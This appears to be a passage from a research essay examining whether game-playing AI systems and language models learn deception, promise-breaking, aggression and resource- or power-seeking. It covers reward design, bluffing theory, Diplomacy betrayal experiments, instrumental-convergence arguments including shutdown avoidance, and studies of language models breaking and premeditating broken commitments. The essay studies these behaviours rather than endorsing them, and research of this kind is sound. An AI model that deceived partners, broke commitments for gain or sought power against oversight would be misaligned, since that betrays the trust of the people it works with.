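A game lasts about 20,000 decisions, and a reward that comes only at the end says little about which of them mattered. Berner and colleagues therefore added rewards for things that players generally agree are good. They set the weights at the start of the project, from their own familiarity with the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. These are the main ones:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
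|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | The hero who gains it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |

The reward for a kill is negative because a kill already brings a lot of gold and experience, and OpenAI wanted to reduce the total. Every reward except the one for winning is multiplied by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes become much stronger and earn more as a game goes on, so without this change the training would have concentrated on the later stages.

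A setting called team spirit, written τ, determines how far heroes share their rewards. If ρᵢ is what hero i has earned and ρ̄ is the average for its team, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero is rewarded only for its own results, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same reward. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. In Berner and colleagues' small-scale tests, low values worked better at the very beginning of training, probably because a hero learns to fight faster when its reward depends on its own actions.

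OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's reward. Because the system was playing against itself, both sides could otherwise have earned a lot of reward by collecting gold and leaving each other alone. With the subtraction, two teams that collect equal amounts of gold at the same time get no net reward for it. For the team as a whole, preventing the enemy from collecting 100 gold is worth as much as collecting 100 gold itself.

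Suppose that ten minutes into a game a hero kills an enemy and gains 300 gold and 400 experience. These amounts are invented, and the example leaves out OpenAI's separate reward for changes in health. The killer earns

(300 × 0.006 + 400 × 0.002 − 0.6) × 0.6 = 1.2

and the victim earns −1 × 0.6 = −0.6. The averages for the two teams are 0.24 and −0.12. After sharing and subtraction, the heroes receive:

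| Team spirit | Killer | Each teammate of the killer | Victim | Each teammate of the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.32 | 0.12 | −0.84 | −0.24 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.19 | −0.70 | −0.28 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.36 | −0.36 |

Each row sums to zero across the ten heroes. Destroying an outermost tower at the same moment would give every hero on the attacking team a reward of 2.25 × 0.6 = 1.35, nearly four times what each receives for the kill at full team spirit.

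### Early attacks, enemy ground and quick returns

Three paths, called lanes, connect the two bases, and each team has a "safe" lane where its heroes can collect gold at less risk. OpenAI observed that the June 2018 version repeatedly gave up its own safe lane in exchange for control of the enemy's. It also ambushed enemy heroes who had advanced too far, and grouped its own heroes to destroy towers before the opponents could organise a defence. It gave early gold to support heroes, who usually have to wait for it, so it reached its full strength in fights sooner.

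Giving up the safe lane was already the prevailing tactic among professionals. Blitz, a professional commentator, said he learned it only after eight years of play, from a leading team. OpenAI Five found it without training on human games, which suggests that the tactic is just a good way to play Dota.

OpenAI Five's playing style changed during training. Berner and colleagues write that the early agents preferred large group fights to building up resources. These agents often won in under 20 minutes if they got ahead, but if they fell behind, they could not recover and lost slowly in games of more than 45 minutes. Later agents still applied pressure when they were winning, but avoided fights and gathered gold when they were losing. They also concentrated resources in their strongest heroes, as human players do. The researchers warn that playing style is hard to analyse rigorously and that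 the reward they used in training probably influenced it.

At one stage all five heroes stayed together in a single lane and fought anyone who came. This brought more reward in the short term but missed the gold in the other two lanes. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random in training and penalising them for leaving, although a later test suggested this had made little difference. So even with a direct reward for gold, the system at times collected too little of it because it fought too much.

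OpenAI Five also spent gold quickly on buybacks, which let a dead hero return to the game immediately instead of waiting. Human players usually save buybacks for later in the game. Player.One reports that early buybacks turned the first game against OG around, and quotes a tweet about earlier test games by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, "the bots buy back, the humans laugh, and then the humans lose". In a commentary on the match, Irpan (2019) was less sure about the tactic, because a system can win while doing some things badly. The reward may have encouraged buybacks, because OpenAI rewarded heroes for gaining gold and deducted nothing when they spent it, so a buyback didn't directly reduce the reward.

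Berner and colleagues also investigated whether the system planned its attacks or just did as much damage as it could at each moment. They trained small additional networks to predict, from the policy's internal state, whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In the first game against OG, two heroes attacked a tower and the predictions for them rose. OG's heroes then chased them away, and the predictions fell to zero.

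Here the internal state indicated a real attack that failed. The same method could help find feints, in which a hero would approach a tower while the prediction stayed low. Berner and colleagues did not use it to look for feints, and they report none by OpenAI Five. A successful prediction would not prove that the policy had a plan, since the internal state could contain signs of what was likely to happen next without any decision to bring it about.

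### The one-against-one bot

The clearest reports of trickery in Dota 2 concern an earlier OpenAI bot, which beat leading professionals in one-on-one matches in August 2017. Engadget's *AI beats top 'Dota 2' players in one-on-one matches* (2017) described the bot as starting the animation for an attack called a raze to make its opponent dodge, when no attack followed.

OpenAI's written accounts do not confirm this. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) states that agents in such matches must learn to "trick, and deceive" their opponents, but does not describe a faked attack. The claim may come from a video of the bot's learned behaviours, though Digital Trends' description of that video mentions dodging razes but not faking them.

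OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a different trick. Two days before the bot's public match, the developers noticed that it was losing a lot of health at the start of each game. They considered going back to an older version, then saw that the bot was baiting its opponents, copies of itself, into attacking too aggressively. Baiting is the reverse of a bluff because it makes the player appear weaker than it is.

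This baiting is better evidence of learned trickery than anything OpenAI published about OpenAI Five. The bot's reward included a term for health, so it was apparently accepting an immediate loss to gain more later. The trick did not last, because opponents also improve in self-play and the bot eventually learned to counter it. In the meantime, the developers used an older version for the opening.

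People could also bait the bot. The professional player Pajkatt drew it into a fight it seemed likely to win, then used healing items to survive. The bot had never played against someone who bought one of those items so early.

The bot also cast razes from places where the enemy could not see it. OpenAI's developers learned from another professional, Sumail, that an opponent's magic wand gains a charge when its owner sees an ability in use. The habit looked like concealment, but its benefit did not depend on what the opponent believed. Casting out of sight denied the charge even to an opponent who knew exactly where the bot was.

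### OG, the public and the ways to win

OpenAI Five beat OG in games of 38 and 21 minutes. Eight months earlier it had lost to a professional team, paiN Gaming, and to a team of Chinese stars. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training with eight times as much computation.

The restriction to 17 heroes probably helped the system against OG, because it had trained with them for months. OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once. With so few heroes, Berner and colleagues could estimate in advance the system's chance of winning each of the 4.9 million possible match-ups, and use these estimates to choose its team. OG's first choice of hero raised the estimate from 52.8% to 65.1% before play began. The estimate came from self-play and may not have been accurate against people, but the choice of heroes mattered. OpenAI (2018) reported that in an August 2018 match,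 the human side won only the game in which the audience had deliberately picked poor heroes for the system.

In the four days of public games, 29 teams beat OpenAI Five, winning 42 games between them. Excluding games that people abandoned lowers its win rate from 99.4% to 99.0%. Brockman told GamesBeat (*OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*) that nobody had found the easy exploits that work against hand-programmed bots.

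One team won ten games in a row against OpenAI Five. According to ONE Esports, its players avoided team fights and attacked buildings in separate lanes. They killed enemy creeps before they reached the base, which kept their own buildings' protection active. They also bought items that did extra damage to buildings, and used invisibility, which OpenAI Five handled poorly, to attack buildings and escape. OpenAI Five was slow to defend its ancient, so the team could destroy it quickly once it was exposed.

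The losses in 2018 had shown a similar weakness. The Wire noted that the system's heroes stayed together even when they had no need to, and Packt Hub reported that they killed more heroes than their opponents did but missed many chances to gather and use resources. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* explained that gold determines how quickly a team can buy upgrades, and that repeatedly killing weak support heroes brings in less of it. OpenAI Five was better at fighting than at collecting resources, and people beat it by refusing to fight. "Resource grabbing" is therefore a poor description of those games.

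### What the gold shows

A system might collect gold because gold helps it win, or because its training rewarded it directly for collecting gold. Both reasons applied to OpenAI Five, so its gold collecting is weak evidence that it learned to treat gold as an instrumental goal.

The direct reward for gold was large compared with the reward for a distant victory, because training discounted later rewards. A reward t seconds away counted for roughly e^(−t/H) of its value, and OpenAI lengthened H from 60 seconds to 840 during training. At H = 180, a win 20 minutes away is worth 5 × e^(−1200/180) ≈ 0.006, the same as one unit of gold at the start of the game. At H = 840, it is worth about 1.2, or 200 gold. For much of its training, the system would have had an incentive to collect gold even if gold had done nothing to help it win.

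An accident showed that OpenAI Five could win more often without earning noticeably more reward. While investigating a fault, a member of the team set 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero. The altered version won about 55% of games against the original but earned roughly the same shaped reward. Berner and colleagues think training had not found the improvement because it barely changed the reward.

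Training with a reward only for winning or losing separates the two explanations better. Berner and colleagues ran one small experiment of this kind with the five-hero game. On their rating scale, a random player scores 0, and a gap of 8.3 points means the stronger side wins about 80% of games. The agent reached 155, well above a hand-written program's score of about 100, but it learned much more slowly than an agent with the usual reward. It played the opening less effectively and learned to coordinate fights towards the end. OpenAI had earlier trained its one-against-one bot the same way, which took about ten times as long, and the bot reached the level of semi-professional players.

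These runs show that an agent can learn to play fairly well without any reward for gold, but OpenAI did not report how much gold the agent collected. Its weak opening may mean that it collected too little, since early gold has the longest time to be useful, but it may have had other problems at that stage. In the five-hero version, scripts bought the equipment, so an agent did not have to discover what gold was for. A more useful experiment would train agents with and without the gold reward to the same level of skill and compare how much gold they collect.

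Map control is better evidence of instrumental resource-seeking than gold, because the reward had no term for holding the enemy's side of the map. A team could lose gold by giving up its safe lane, and OpenAI took the system's willingness to do this for map control as a sign of long-term planning. But map control brought towers, which carried large rewards of their own, often within minutes, so the system may have been giving up a small reward for a larger one. It learned to take territory as a means to something else, possibly the next tower more than victory.

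### Teammates and enemies in one formula

At full team spirit, the reward for every hero reduces to

rᵢ = ρ̄(own team) − ρ̄(enemy team)

The first term encourages cooperation and the second encourages aggression. A hero receives the same reward whether it collects gold itself or leaves it to a teammate who can use it better, and it also gains whenever an enemy loses reward. Blitz likened OpenAI Five to "five selfless players", while its opponents faced ambushes and constant attacks. The same training produced a single policy that cooperated with teammates and attacked opponents.

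OpenAI found that the system could also play alongside human teammates, although it had trained only with copies of itself. Sheever, a Dota 2 commentator, said that one of its heroes had given its life for her. The public later played more than 34,000 games with the system as a teammate, according to ONE Esports. OpenAI saw it as a hopeful sign that a competitive system could so easily be made cooperative.

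OpenAI Five had been trained to cooperate with copies of itself. Replacing some of those copies with people tested whether its teamwork depended on familiar partners. It seems to have coped, though the evidence is mostly players' impressions. The experiment did not test whether OpenAI Five would betray its teammates if it could gain by doing so, because Dota 2, unlike Diplomacy, fixes the teams before play begins.

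## How rewards and rules set the amount of betrayal, bluffing and aggression

OpenAI Five could have collected gold because it was rewarded for doing so directly, or because it learned that gold helps win games. Feints, early attacks and broken promises could also have several causes. One way to separate these causes is to look at games small enough to solve on paper, and at experiments in which researchers changed the incentives and watched what the agents did.

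### Why good poker players bluff

The mathematician Harold Kuhn published Kuhn poker in 1950. The game uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one unit into the pot and receive one card. The first player can bet one more unit or check, which means passing. If the first player checks, the second player has the same choice. After either player bets, the other can call by matching the bet or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

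A bet with the jack is a bluff, because the jack always loses when the players compare cards. Suppose the first player bets the jack with probability b and the king with probability k, and always checks the queen. A second player who holds the queen and faces a bet loses 1 by folding. Calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king. The two choices are equally good when

(2b − 2k) / (b + k) = −1, which gives k = 3b

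If the first player bets the king more than three times as often as the jack, the second player should always fold the queen, so extra bluffs make money. If the first player bets the king less than three times as often, the second player should always call with the queen, so bluffs lose money. In equilibrium, the first player bets the king exactly three times as often as the jack. The probability of betting the king, k, cannot exceed 1, so the probability of betting the jack, b, lies between 0 and 1/3.

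The same reasoning gives the second player's calling rate with the queen. With the jack, the first player loses 1 by checking. Betting loses 2 against the king. Against the queen, it loses 2 with probability c, when the second player calls, and wins 1 otherwise. Bluffing averages −1 + (1 − 3c)/2, which equals the −1 from checking when c = 1/3.

So at equilibrium a bluff earns no more than a check. Bluffing helps the first player when they hold the king. Betting the king earns 7/6 on average if the second player calls with the queen a third of the time, but only 1 if the second player always folds it. The table gives the first player's average result against an opponent who plays the best reply. In every row, the first player always bets the king and, after checking the queen, calls a bet two-thirds of the time.

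| How often the first player bluffs with the jack | Best reply with the queen | Average result per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | −2/18 |
| One time in three | Fold or call | −1/18 |
| Always | Call | −5/18 |

Even with perfect play, the first player loses 1/18 of a unit per hand. Never bluffing doubles that loss, and always bluffing makes it five times as large. The first player can avoid bluffing without losing more only by also never betting the king, which means hiding strong cards instead of exaggerating weak ones. The second player has no such alternative and, in equilibrium, has to bet the jack a third of the time after a check.

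The amount of bluffing also depends on the size of the bet. If the players bet s units instead of one, the ratio of jack bets to king bets that leaves the queen's holder indifferent is s/(2 + s), which is 1/3 for a bet of one unit and 1/2 for a bet of two. Changing the bet size alone therefore changes how much a good player bluffs.

It is less clear that this kind of bluff deceives anyone. If an opponent holds the queen and knows the first player's strategy, a bet lowers their estimate of the chance of a jack from one in two to one in four, and over many hands the new estimate is right. When the first player does hold the jack, the bet has moved the opponent further from the truth, but the opponent knows how often this happens. Such an opponent is uncertain but doesn't regularly hold false beliefs, which Park and colleagues' definition of deception requires.

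A policy trained only to win can therefore learn to bluff without copying humans. AlphaStar's feints could have the same origin, because a player whose first visible move always revealed the real attack would be easy to defend against. Kuhn poker makes this explanation plausible, but AlphaStar could also have learned to feint from human replays.

### Scarce apples and aggression

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied aggression in a game where attacking is optional. Two agents moved around a small grid collecting apples. An agent earned a reward of 1 for each apple it took, and apples grew back after a set number of time steps. The agents could also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits removed an agent from the game for a set time. Hitting the other agent earned no reward, so the only reason to fire was to have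 the apples to oneself.

The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out of the game. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting, then measured how often the agents fired while both were in play. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful or the rival soon came back. These differences appeared early in training, and when further training changed the firing rate, it almost always increased.

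An agent gains more from removing its rival when apples are scarce. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent can pick at most 10 apples in 100 steps. If 20 apples grow back in that time, both agents can pick at full speed, and removing the rival gains nothing. If only 10 grow back, each agent gets about 5 when they share and 10 when it is alone, so removing the rival for 100 steps gains an agent about 5 apples. With fewer apples to pick, an agent also gives up less by spending time aiming.

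Leibo and colleagues then matched agents from the peaceful settings against agents from the aggressive ones. Most of the resulting conflicts were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got.

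How agents behaved depended on their design as well as the game. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards attacked more, because firing takes time now and brings apples later. Agents with larger networks also attacked more, and the researchers' explanation is that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, two wolves earned more by catching their prey together, and larger networks made the agents more cooperative. In both games, greater capacity helped agents learn the more difficult behaviour, which was attacking in the first and teamwork in the second.

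These agents were tiny, with two layers of 32 units each, and their attacks involved no deception. The experiment is useful because the researchers changed the incentive while keeping the learning method the same. Researchers still use games of this type to study cooperation, and *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a faster set of them.

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are zero-sum games, so anything that weakens the opponent helps, however many resources are on the map. OpenAI also built this into its Dota 2 training reward by subtracting the enemy team's average reward from each hero's. If Leibo and colleagues had subtracted the rival's apples in the same way, removing the rival would have helped an agent even when apples were plentiful. The goal of beating an opponent is therefore enough to explain much of the aggression in the two video games.

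### Broken deals and punishment

Diplomacy gives players a reason to keep the peace for a while, so how often a good player breaks it depends on how the others respond. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind tested this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, using agents that made formal deals instead of writing messages. The agents learned their basic strategy by imitating human games and then through reinforcement learning. The researchers kept that strategy fixed and added separate, hand-designed negotiation algorithms.

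The agents could make two kinds of deal, both lasting one turn. In a peace deal, each side agreed not to move into the other's provinces or supply centres. In an exact deal, each side agreed to a complete set of orders. To find an exact deal worth offering, an agent simulated the next turn many times and looked for the one with the highest value of

(dᵢ − dᵢ⁰) × (dⱼ − dⱼ⁰)

where d is a player's estimated chance of winning with the deal and d⁰ its chance without it. The product is high only if both players gain, so the agents tended to propose deals that the other side would accept. When the rules made deals binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not. With peace deals alone, they won up to 56% more often.

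Kramár and colleagues then made the deals non-binding and added agents, called deviators, that broke them. A simple deviator agreed to deals as usual and then chose its orders as if it had never made them. A conditional deviator assumed that its partner would keep the deal, and broke it whenever it estimated that doing so would improve its own chances. Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as agents that kept every deal, over 10,000 games for each mix of players.

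The conditional deviator negotiated exactly as the honest agents did, with no plan to betray anyone, and considered breaking a deal only when it chose its orders. Like Cicero, it chose them after negotiations ended and expected other players to do more or less what they had said. The experiment shows how much an agent can gain by acting this way when its partners never respond to a broken promise.

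The researchers next gave the honest agents two ways to respond. Some refused all further deals with an agent that had broken one. Others, the sanctioning agents, went on to attack its prospects for the rest of the game, choosing the orders with the highest value of

Vᵢ − αVⱼ, with α = 1

where Vᵢ is the agent's own chance of winning and Vⱼ the deviator's. For example, suppose one set of orders leaves the agent with a 20% chance and the deviator with 30%, and another leaves them with 17% and 15%. The sanctioning agent chooses the second, giving up three points of its own chance to take fifteen from the deviator.

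Refusing further deals with deviators reduced their advantage and sometimes removed it. Sanctions worked better. When most players used them, conditional deviators won much less often than the agents they had betrayed. Breaking a deal still brought the same benefit on that turn, but the other players' later responses meant that constant betrayal no longer gave an overall advantage.

A cleverer deviator would choose its moment, so Kramár and colleagues built one that kept its deals until two conditions were met. The immediate gain had to be above one threshold, and the other side's ability to retaliate had to be below another. They tried many pairs of thresholds against six sanctioning agents, with more than 40,000 games for each pair. These are the results for the best pair under each kind of deal:

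| | Peace deals | Exact deals |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wins compared with a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Share of deals kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first break | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a break | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of games with a break that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The advantage is very small. If every game had a single winner, 1.7% more wins would mean winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. But the deviator kept nearly all its promises and broke the few that mattered, usually late in the game, and then won more than half the time against six opponents. People sometimes play Diplomacy the same way. A low rate of broken promises, such as Cicero's, therefore doesn't show that the broken ones were unimportant.

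Punishing betrayal also lowers the punishing agent's own chance of winning, so agents that kept learning might stop doing it, and betrayal would then become advantageous again. Kramár and colleagues found that their population of sanctioning agents was almost, but not completely, stable. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a system of reputations, might help.

The researchers wrote the deviators themselves and tuned only two numbers, so the experiment measures how much an agent gains from betrayal under different conditions, not whether it would discover betrayal through training alone. Punishment of this kind also cannot explain much of Cicero's restraint, because Cicero's value network trained on games without messages and had no broken promises to learn from. The restraint more likely came from Cicero's human-like play and from messages written to fit its current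 plan.

### The argument that almost any goal makes resources useful

The warning about AI acquiring resources also applies outside games. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their designers explicitly counteract this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the idea into his instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental goals are useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

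Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the argument about resources into a simple mathematical model. In their model, an agent acts in a world of separate regions, and some of its actions require resources. Extra resources never remove an option and sometimes make a better plan possible. An agent that follows the best plan will therefore usually take any resources that yield more than it uses to get them, even from a region it otherwise does not care about. It will trade with others only as long as it gains more by trade than by force.

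Alliances in Diplomacy fit that last condition quite well. The assumption that resources return at least what was spent to get them fits StarCraft less well, because an early attack can win the game before a worker has gathered as much as it took to build.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved more general results. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, over many possible reward functions:

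POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. Each reward is multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step it is delayed. The fraction in front rescales the result.

An agent at a fork can go left to one final state or right to a choice of three, and it will stay forever in whichever it reaches. If each final state has a random reward between 0 and 1, the place just after the left turn has a power of 1/2, and the place just after the right turn has 3/4. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the best state is on the right. The path with more options is therefore better for most goals, but not for a quarter of them.

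The proofs work by swapping rewards between states in this way, and they hold under specific conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent's policy is optimal for its reward.
- The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, as the three states on the right contain a match for the one on the left.
- For the results about where an agent ends up, including its tendency to avoid shutdown, the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run.

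"Most" here means most ways of assigning the rewards, and designers do not pick rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think it may still be hard to choose a reward that avoids the problem. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents will accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

None of the three game-playing systems meets these conditions. Players in StarCraft II and Dota 2 cannot see the whole map, players in Diplomacy cannot see one another's private agreements, and each system learned a policy that people could sometimes beat. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to such cases, but that is also a prediction.

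Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that agents will not necessarily pursue power just because it is useful to them. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that agents will pursue power, one has to show that nothing else they value holds them back, and the claim that they will disempower humanity also requires showing that they will pursue power to an extreme degree.

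The objection is strong for systems with many values but weak inside a game. AlphaStar was rewarded for winning and for following human strategies, but not for sparing its opponent, so it had nothing equivalent to Thorstad's scruples. If taking a base helped it win, we should expect training to favour taking it. For the same reason, the games are poor evidence about systems that have other values.

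In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis that they will, but doubts how much it predicts. He shows that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. The thesis predicts more, however, about an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. StarCraft players face the ranking problem when they choose between workers and soldiers, because both are forms of power and which is better depends on the opponent. The thesis would have fitted AlphaStar's early rushes and its later preference for workers equally well.

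The games are also a limited test of the thesis because it covers a wide range of goals, and each system had essentially one. A fairer test would give agents in the same game different goals, such as surviving, exploring the map or building one type of unit, and check whether they all gathered more resources than their goals required.

### Where the resource grabbing came from

A system might collect resources because its developers rewarded it for doing so, because it copied people, because the rules count resources as winning, or because it learned that resources help it win. Only the last of these would make the behaviour an example of a learned instrumental goal. The three systems differ in which explanations remain open:

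| Possible source | Cicero | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward for resources | No separate reward, but centres are the score | Ruled out | Present |
| Imitation of people | Present | Present | Ruled out |
| Rules that count resources as winning | Present | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Learning that resources help to win | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Cicero is the least informative of the three, because supply centres in Diplomacy are both a source of force and the score itself. Kramár and colleagues note that a player's chance of winning closely follows the number of centres it holds. Cicero's games therefore cannot show whether it expanded to gain force or to raise its score.

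The rules of StarCraft don't explain AlphaStar's resource gathering, because a player gets no credit for unspent minerals, and DeepMind did not reward it for holding resources either. Imitation is much harder to rule out, since AlphaStar started by copying human players, who build workers and new bases. The best sign that more than imitation was involved is the shift towards building extra workers early in the league.

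OpenAI Five had no human games to copy. Gold does not count towards victory in Dota 2, but OpenAI rewarded the system for every unit of gold it gained.

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both gathered resources, but possibly for different reasons. AlphaStar had no direct reward for resources, but it might have gathered minerals because the human players it learned from did. OpenAI Five had no human examples, but it might have gathered gold because OpenAI rewarded it for doing so. Even taken together, the two results therefore do not show that either system learned that resources lead to victory. It would be surprising if such strong players had learned nothing of the kind, but their results do not show how much of the behaviour this explains.

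The apple-gathering agents come closer to a clear example of learned instrumental aggression. They had no human games to copy, no reward for hitting a rival, and no rule that counted removing one as success. They learned to remove rivals because it brought them more apples. Their apple gathering is not evidence of instrumental resource gathering, because the apples were rewarded directly.

The closest experiments on resource gathering are the ones in which OpenAI rewarded Dota 2 agents only for winning or losing. The main reason left for those agents to collect gold was that they had learned it helps them win, so counting their gold would have shown fairly directly how much they collected for that reason. DeepMind also trained a version of AlphaStar without human data, but it played too badly for us to learn much from it about strong players.

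Researchers could settle the question for Diplomacy by changing how a player wins. Suppose the winner were whoever held one named province after a fixed number of turns, while supply centres still supported units as before. Agents trained under this rule, without human games or any reward for holding centres, would have reason to take centres only for the units they support. If the agents still spread across the map, they would have learned to use centres as a means of winning. If they took only the centres they needed to reach and hold the named province, the wider expansion in ordinary Diplomacy would owe more to the scoring rule.

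## What betrayal inside a game can reveal about a disposition

AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and Cicero do nothing outside their games, so their play cannot show how they would behave elsewhere. A single general-purpose language model can play Diplomacy, manage a simulated hospital and answer a customer's email, so researchers can check whether it behaves the same way in all three.

### Language models at the Diplomacy board

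Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, wrote software that describes the board in text, so that ordinary language models can play the full game, including the negotiation, without any training on it. To measure how reliable the models were, they tracked four of them, each playing France in eight games. One copy of the language model GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and a second copy compared each promise with the orders France entered next.

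On average, the models broke between 35.2% of their promises (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi K2). These are shares of promises, so they cannot be set beside Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages. The rates depended heavily on the kind of promise:

| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack, or to protect | 18.9% | 28.7% | 34.1% | 49.3% |
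| To stay out of a conflict | 10.4% | 23.2% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| To attack someone together | 59.8% | 78.1% | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| To support another player | 65.8% | 76.0% | 74.4% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood what they would give up by keeping each promise, so they kept the easy ones and broke those that would most limit their freedom. But the same pattern could come from incompetence, because a player can keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by doing nothing in particular, while a promise of support requires an order that exactly matches the ally's move.

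The models often got support orders wrong. The game software rejected 6% to 14% of all their orders as invalid, and about half of their support orders failed, in some cases because the order had no effect. The prompt listed the ways a model could support its own units, but the model had to work out how to support another player's. The second judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that tried to help an ally but wrote the wrong order could be counted as betraying it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes promises that an agent could never have kept from feasible ones that it later breaks, and the rates for Diplomacy may include both.

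The first judge's instructions also defined promises broadly. They counted "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements, so the judge could count a suggestion that the other player ignored as a broken promise. In a check on 50 messages, three judges agreed 84% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was a moderate 0.5.

The differences between models are more informative than the overall rates. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke promises of joint attacks about equally often, but Kimi K2 broke promises of protection or non-aggression more than twice as often as Gemini. Clumsiness is a weaker explanation for breaking this second kind of promise, since a player can usually keep a promise not to attack by sending its units elsewhere. Some of the overall gap comes from the mix of promises each model made. Joint attacks made up 47.9%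 of Kimi K2's promises and 25.2% of Gemini's. If Gemini had made the same mix as Kimi K2, its overall rate of broken promises would have risen by about 6 points, roughly a third of the gap.

Duffy and colleagues also gave each model the goal "Achieve world domination by controlling 18 supply centers" and told it to expand aggressively. After each negotiation, they asked it to list the moves it had agreed to and say whether it intended to carry them out, which presents keeping an agreement as optional. Agreements are optional in Diplomacy, but prompting a model this way makes a broken promise weaker evidence about its disposition.

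In a separate experiment, the researchers used stronger wording, telling the models that holding a position never wins and that their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. The new wording may partly have taught the models to play better, since another small model, Devstral-Small, went from three wins in ten games to nine. Even so, if a few sentences can change a model's aggression this much, its aggression in one version of the game is weak evidence of how it tends to behave.

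### Whether the model planned to break its promise

As with Cicero, a broken promise alone does not show what the model intended. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in simple one-round games and found that they did not take the action they had announced in about 56.6% of scenarios. Most of the models did this without mentioning that they were breaking a promise.

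In a second study, members of the same team asked models for their plans in advance. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose what to do. The researchers counted a breach as premeditated if the agent had written in its plan that it would announce one action and take another, and then did so.

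When all five agents were copies of the same model, the rate of broken commitments varied enormously between games:

| Model | Lowest rate in any game | Highest rate in any game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

No single number describes how reliable any of these models is. In some of the games with the highest rates, the models had written more than 90% of their breaches into their private plans beforehand. But when GPT-5.2 played a game in which one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses, it had written only 4.5% of its breaches into its plans. The plans are also just text that the model wrote when asked, and Shi and colleagues warn that they may not reflect what produced the final choice.

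Some of the broken promises harmed nobody. In one game, five diners split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal, though all of them do better if everyone orders the cheap one. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. Llama-4-Maverick broke its word slightly more often, in 98.4% of cases, but it announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one. Its copies did better than the GPT-5.2 group. The two models look nearly identical if we only count broken promises, although only GPT-5.2 was taking advantage of the others.

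Experience also affected behavior in the same game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every commitment in the first round but only 6% in the second, after it had seen the results. These findings count against the idea that a model has a fixed tendency to break its word. It could still have a conditional tendency, such as breaking promises whenever that benefits it. To test for one, researchers would have to state the condition in advance, because otherwise they could explain any pattern of results afterwards.

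### Letting the model choose whether to deceive

Many studies of deception in games assign the model a deceptive role. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us, in which impostors secretly kill their crewmates and then try to talk their way out of suspicion. Vague or evasive statements made up 91.2% of the deceptive messages, and outright falsehoods made up 2.2%. The results help show how the model deceives, but not whether it prefers to deceive, because the researchers told the impostors to play that part.

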